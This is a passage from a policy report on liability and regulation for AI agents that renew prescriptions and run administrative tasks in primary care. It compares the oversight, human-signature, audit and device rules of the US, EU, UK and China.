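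The rule could also give a developer a reason not to collect reports of errors, and a practice a reason not to count its misfiled results, because knowing about errors would increase their share of responsibility. Responsibility must therefore depend on what each party should have known, as it already does in negligence law. A developer that sells an agent to 500 practices should have a way to learn that blood results are going missing at 20 of them.

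Dividing liability into shares can also leave a patient short if one party cannot pay. Suppose a court awards the woman £400,000 and holds the practice 60 per cent responsible and the developer 40 per cent. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, she receives £240,000. If she can claim the whole sum from either, as Utah's draft would allow, she receives £400,000 and the practice has to cover the developer's £160,000. This is fairer to her but could ruin a small practice, which would have good reason to avoid young companies or avoid delegation altogether.

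Compulsory insurance for developers would make that outcome less likely, and practices can ask developers to carry it before any law requires it. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from a US malpractice insurance programme, advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer and the removal of disclaimers from its terms of service. The slides assess risk partly by the chance that a clinician, the patient or another system will catch an error in time. On that measure, an A3 prescription should cost more to insure than an A2 one, unless the practice can show that its gate catches what a GP would have caught. Insurers have seen few claims of this kind, so their prices will be partly guesswork for some years.

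Before an English practice lets an agent act without a signature, it should obtain written confirmation that the state indemnity scheme covers those actions. The scheme has paid clinical negligence claims against NHS general practices since April 2019, but it developed around clinicians' decisions. The same is true of the support that defence bodies give individual doctors in disciplinary cases, so Dr Shah should ask hers whether it would represent her in a case about a policy for the agent, as well as one about a prescription.

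## What existing rules require in the US, the EU and the UK

Besides liability law, which applies after an agent has harmed someone, there are rules that apply before a practice starts using one. Many of them depend on what the software is for. In the US, the EU and the UK, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A program that only books appointments is not a medical device in any of them, even though a missed booking can harm a patient.

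### Which agents the FDA treats as devices

The FDA enforces US device law, which applies to each function of a product separately. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of function from the definition of a device. One is administrative support, which by statute includes appointment schedules, billing and "population health management". Another is decision support for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four tests that decision support must pass to be exempt:

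1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result in the record.
3. It supports a professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

An agent that reminds a GP about the overdue potassium test (A0) is almost certainly exempt. The FDA's examples include reminders for diabetic blood tests and a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. An A1 agent recommends one course of action, so it could fail the third test. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

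The guidance does not address a finished prescription that needs only a click (A2). The closest example is a treatment plan that a clinician should review, revise and finalize, which the FDA also leaves unregulated. At A3 the agent seems to be a device, because no professional is making a decision for it to support. The guidance never mentions agents, but it classes an app that calculates insulin doses for patients as a device, partly because the user is not a professional.

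The fourth test relies on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on software. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the FDA revised the guidance on 6 January, replacing the 2022 version. The FDA still reasons that this bias is strongest when people are short of time, so software for urgent decisions cannot be exempt. For other decisions, the maker should disclose the software's inputs, how it works, how well it performed in studies and which patient data are missing. These disclosures allow a GP to check a recommendation but do not ensure that the GP does so. Because the test depends on what the maker intended, the software does not become a device if a GP approves forty renewals in two minutes.

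The FDA has cleared at least one product built on a language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc's software as covering a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, with clinicians supervising. This resembles the policy gate, because ordinary code makes the decision and the model only handles the conversation with the patient. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain such clearances.

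### What the FDA is considering for agents

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper that covers agents, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says on its web page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

The paper grades each function on two scales. The first runs from plain information, through information that directs someone to act, to supervised action and finally autonomous action. Adding "talk to your doctor" to information that directs someone to act does not make it less directive. The second scale rates the consequences of a wrong output. Innolitics ranks autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

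An agent that renews ramipril at A3 acts autonomously, and its mistakes usually do little harm but occasionally kill. The FDA would have to decide whether to base the rating on the usual outcome or the worst one. If it used the worst, nearly every prescription would be rated severe, and the scale would no longer distinguish ramipril from warfarin.

Developers would then test the finished product rather than the AI model alone. One of the ten testing areas the paper lists is specific to agents and covers planning within safe limits, recognising errors in tools, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Taken literally, the last item would keep prescriptions at A2.

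After these tests, the developer would confirm that the product works in care, using one or more of five methods. The simplest uses past records. In shadow deployment, the agent handles real requests, but its outputs stay hidden and affect nobody. This would suit prescription renewals well, because a practice could compare thousands of the agent's decisions with those a GP made without seeing them. The other three methods use trained actors, clinicians' ratings of real cases, or a prospective study.

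The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has argued for this approach since 2024, on the grounds that trials test one fixed version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can also find injuries too rare to show up in a pilot.

The case for requiring less evidence before sale is weakest in primary care, because it depends on someone reporting injuries afterward. US federal rules require hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they exempt physicians' offices. If the FDA does relax its evidence requirements, it should extend the reporting duty to practices that use autonomous software.

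Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices. The discussion paper also does not specify how much evidence each position on the two scales requires, or how the scales relate to the three existing device classes. The FDA acknowledges that some agents are devices and others are not, and proposes no separate framework for agents.

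Comments closed on 19 October. In response, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper will inform future guidance. Covington expects that guidance could take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

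### Products, people and the policy in between

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated use, but federal law bars it from interfering with how a practitioner uses a legally marketed device for her own patient. State medical boards license and discipline doctors, but they do not approve software.

Neither the FDA nor the medical board reviews an action policy. Suppose a practice buys a cleared agent and sets its own conditions, including one that accepts a blood test up to 14 months old. The FDA has examined the product, and the board has licensed Dr Shah, the GP who wrote the policy, but nobody has examined the 14-month limit. The missing ninth condition in the case of the misfiled potassium result was also a fault in the policy, and neither regulator would have seen it before the injury.

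The gap is wider when a practice builds an agent itself from a general-purpose model. The model's developer can truthfully say it never intended the model to renew prescriptions. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for use in their own practice. An American counterpart of Burnett Edgar could therefore start using a prescribing agent without telling the FDA.

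The FDA's proposed tests draw on how medicine evaluates and credentials clinicians, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Landi reported that the medical boards' federation wants to hold autonomous AI to doctors' standards. If both succeed, a company might face two regulators for the same agent, but a policy like Dr Shah's could still go unexamined unless one of them also covers local settings.

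### Where US law already requires a person

The clearest limit applies to controlled drugs, such as opioids. Under the Drug Enforcement Administration's rules on electronic prescriptions (21 CFR Part 1311), someone else may prepare the prescription, but only the practitioner may sign it, using two separate forms of identification. She may sign several prescriptions together only if they are for the same patient. In this report's terms, federal law fixes these drugs at A2 and bans batch approval. It sets no similar limit on drugs that are not controlled, such as ramipril. These require a prescription from a licensed practitioner, but federal law leaves it to the states to decide who counts as one.

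State laws that require a human decision mostly apply to insurers. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 815, bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", meaning a refusal to cover treatment as unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. Pierce adds in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that a qualified human must make that decision and that the state's insurance department may audit insurers' algorithms. California has required a licensed professional to make such decisions since January 2025.

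These laws protect patients only from a machine's refusals, which makes sense for insurers because they save money by refusing. But wrongly approving a ramipril prescription can be more dangerous than wrongly refusing one.

A few states regulate AI in clinical care more closely. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 forbids AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan the AI recommends. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's health, but not on administrative messages such as appointment reminders. No disclaimer is needed if a licensed professional reads the message first, and the law does not require a careful reading, so a glance is enough.

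The Texas Medical Association wants a broader rule. According to Pierce, its 2026 policy opposes AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, and the association persuaded the AMA to seek laws requiring such tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. Such laws would be hard to reconcile with Utah's waiver.

### Voluntary guidance for American practices

The most specific American guidance on agents is *Agentic AI*, published by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies. It applies to software that uses tools over several steps, whether medical or administrative, so it covers agents that only schedule appointments. It excludes chatbots that do not act on other systems.

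CHAI's guidance covers limits on what an agent may read and write, human verification, audit logs, and escalation. An agent may reach the same result by different routes, so evaluators may have no single correct sequence to compare it with. CHAI therefore advises them to have experts judge the steps of a proposed plan, or to compare the steps with a set of acceptable plans. When the workflow can be written out in full beforehand, as it can for prescription renewal but not for filing hospital letters, CHAI regards the use as narrower and easier to monitor.

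The Joint Commission, which accredits US health organisations, and CHAI issued broader guidance in September 2025. They ask organisations to set up governance for AI, protect data, monitor quality, assess bias, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, but it could become compulsory in effect if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation. That condition would not bind the many small practices that never seek accreditation.

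### The European Union's device rules

National authorities enforce the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in all three classes before they are sold.

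The wording fits software that informs a decision better than software that makes one. But it would be strange to put an agent that issues ramipril in a lower class than one that only recommends it, so class IIa or IIb seems likely. The maker must define the device's intended purpose and control its known risks. The intended purpose sets a rough limit on the agent's actions, since a company cannot sell an agent for renewing prescriptions and advertise it for starting them.

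Administrative software, such as booking and billing tools, is also not a medical device here. Software that works out which patients need a potassium test probably is, because it monitors individuals for a medical purpose. A recall agent both identifies patients who need tests and books them in, so its maker has a reason to describe it as a scheduling tool to avoid the device rules.

A health institution that builds a device for its own patients is exempt from most of the regulation. It must still meet the general safety requirements, run a quality system and justify why no product on the market would be suitable. A European practice that writes its own agent must therefore do more than an American one, but no notified body checks the work.

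EU medicines law also limits what an agent may do, whatever its class. Directive 2001/83/EC defines a prescription as one issued by a professional person qualified to do so, which excludes software. National law determines who qualifies. An A3 renewal of the kind Utah is preparing to allow would therefore need a change in the law.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and requires that some others be disclosed as AI. Medical software is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, so a ramipril agent in class IIa or above would be high-risk, but a class I device would not. An agent that a practice builds for itself would also seem not to be high-risk, because no notified body is involved.

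Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risk and degree of autonomy. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. The Act would therefore allow an A3 agent, provided somebody could supervise it and step in.

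Article 26 places the matching duty on deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to this report's definition of human authority, but it doesn't mention time. "Support" could include time, and a regulator should make clear that it does.

For medical devices, both articles apply from 2 August 2028, unless the pending proposal to move devices to another part of the Act takes effect first. Annex III lists software that triages emergency patients, so both articles apply to that software earlier, from 2 December 2027.

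Developers already have to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty took effect in August 2026. If an agent texts a patient about her blood test, the message has to make clear that an AI sent it.

### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may restrict agents more than the AI Act does. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When the decision uses health data, the main exception is explicit consent, and the other is a law that serves a substantial public interest.

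The article also covers administrative agents, because it applies based on the effect of a decision, whether or not the software is a medical device. On the recall list described earlier, the patient in 180th place waits about nine weeks. If software alone produced the ranking and the delay matters to her health, the practice may need her explicit consent, which few practices would think to ask for.

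Having a receptionist work down the recall list may not stop the ranking from counting as an automated decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A ranking that staff always follow looks similar. However, no court appears to have applied this reasoning to a recall list, and a practice could argue that delaying a routine check by a few weeks is not significant.

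### The United Kingdom's device rules and their reform

The MHRA enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. The 2002 regulations derive from older EU directives, which place much medical software in class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The same ramipril agent could therefore need assessment by a notified body in the EU but only its manufacturer's declaration in Great Britain.

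The MHRA is partway through replacing these rules. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and planned pre-sale rules would move more software into higher risk classes. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme for testing how to regulate difficult AI products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

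The British rules have generally not applied to software that a practice like Burnett Edgar makes and uses only for its own patients, because the practice never places it on the market.

Prescribing law sets a firmer limit. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a prescription needs the signature of an authorised practitioner, such as a doctor or a qualified nurse or pharmacist prescriber. An electronic prescription needs an advanced electronic signature, which the signer must be able to keep under their sole control. An agent that signed with a GP's credentials would break that condition. The hypothetical ramipril renewal is therefore lawful in England at A2 but not at A3.

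Electronic repeat dispensing, an existing NHS service, offers much of the same benefit. A GP signs once for a series of supplies lasting up to a year, and the pharmacist checks with the patient before handing over each one. An agent could monitor the record and alert the practice to cancel the remaining supplies if a blood test became overdue. The agent would then be stopping treatment that a GP had authorised rather than issuing it. This requires no change in the law, although a wrongly cancelled prescription can leave a patient without tablets.

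### NHS safety standards and guidance

England has two standards for health software. DCB0129 covers the organisations that make it, and DCB0160 covers those that use it. Both are mandatory in the NHS under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They apply to software that supports direct patient care, whether or not it is a medical device. This would include software that files letters or runs recall lists, but probably not software that reconciles payment claims.

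Under DCB0160, a practice must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. It must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case before the software goes live. For the ramipril agent, the officer might enter "renewal despite an abnormal result" as a hazard and "laboratory report filed in the wrong place" as a cause. The officer could then have found the missing ninth condition while looking for a control, before the woman collapsed.

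NHS England does not approve each safety case under the standards, so a poor one can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The standards also predate agents. They require a practice to control hazards, but they do not mention a policy gate, daily limits on actions or a record of each decision. A small practice may have to borrow a safety officer from a regional NHS body, and that officer may never have encountered an agent.

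NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, first issued in April 2025, applies both standards to these products. Under the guidance, scribes that use generative AI to summarise a consultation are likely to be medical devices, while those that only transcribe it are likely not to be. Agents had no equivalent guidance when Burnett Edgar called for it in August 2026. A practice can work out most of its duties from existing rules, but they are spread across device law, medicines law, safety standards and data protection.

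British data protection law has also diverged from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions but kept strict conditions for decisions that use health data. It defines a decision as solely automated if a person had no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This is the nearest any of the three jurisdictions has come to a legal test of whether a person's signature counts as real involvement in a decision. Where the test applies depends on how the regulator and the courts interpret "meaningful", and on whether a prescription renewal or a place on a list is a significant decision.

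### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

In China, the National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules on internet diagnosis and treatment require the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally. They prohibit using AI to generate prescriptions automatically and using software in place of the doctor.

The rule is easy to understand and leaves a company little room to relabel its product. But it doesn't distinguish between drugs or patients, so it treats renewing ramipril for a stable patient like a first prescription for warfarin. Read literally, it might also prohibit the A2 arrangement, in which software fills in the form and a doctor signs it.

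### The three jurisdictions compared

The table shows the rules for agents in primary care as of December 2026. "Binding" means that some legal duty exists, though it may not cover every agent.

| | Action limits | Audit trail | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding for controlled drugs, which the practitioner must sign for; state law decides who may prescribe others. Voluntary for other actions (CHAI) | Binding for access to records. Voluntary for decision records (CHAI) | Binding in some states, mainly for insurers' refusals and psychotherapy. Voluntary elsewhere |
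| European Union | Binding for prescriptions and for a device's intended purpose. Absent for most administrative actions | Absent for decision records; binding from August 2028 for high-risk devices | Binding for significant automated decisions; binding from August 2028 for high-risk devices |
| United Kingdom | Binding for prescriptions. Binding in England for hazards in direct care, though the practice chooses the controls | Absent for decision records | Binding for significant automated decisions. Binding in England for a named clinical safety officer |

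The most important gap in these rules concerns administrative agents. For example, an agent might file a hospital letter and miss the letter's request for a potassium test. In the United States, the maker can present the agent as administrative support, so the FDA has no role, and CHAI's guidance is optional. In the EU, the agent is probably not a device, in which case the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would not apply to it even in 2028. Only England requires the practice to have considered the hazard in advance.

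The English approach looks better suited to primary care than widening the definition of a medical device, because it places the duty on the organisation that knows how its letters arrive and who reads them. A wider definition would cover thousands of booking and messaging tools, most of them harmless, and regulators already struggle with the devices they have. The English approach depends on someone competent checking the safety case, which nobody is currently required to do.

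Existing rules are weakest on audit trails. A practice in any of the three jurisdictions can lawfully run an agent without recording which version of the policy applied or why the gate allowed an action. After an injury, the patient, the practice and the developer would have to rely on whatever records the supplier had kept.

A GP who signs 200 renewals in ten minutes would satisfy the rules on prescriptions in London, Paris or Chicago, even though those rules look strong by comparison.
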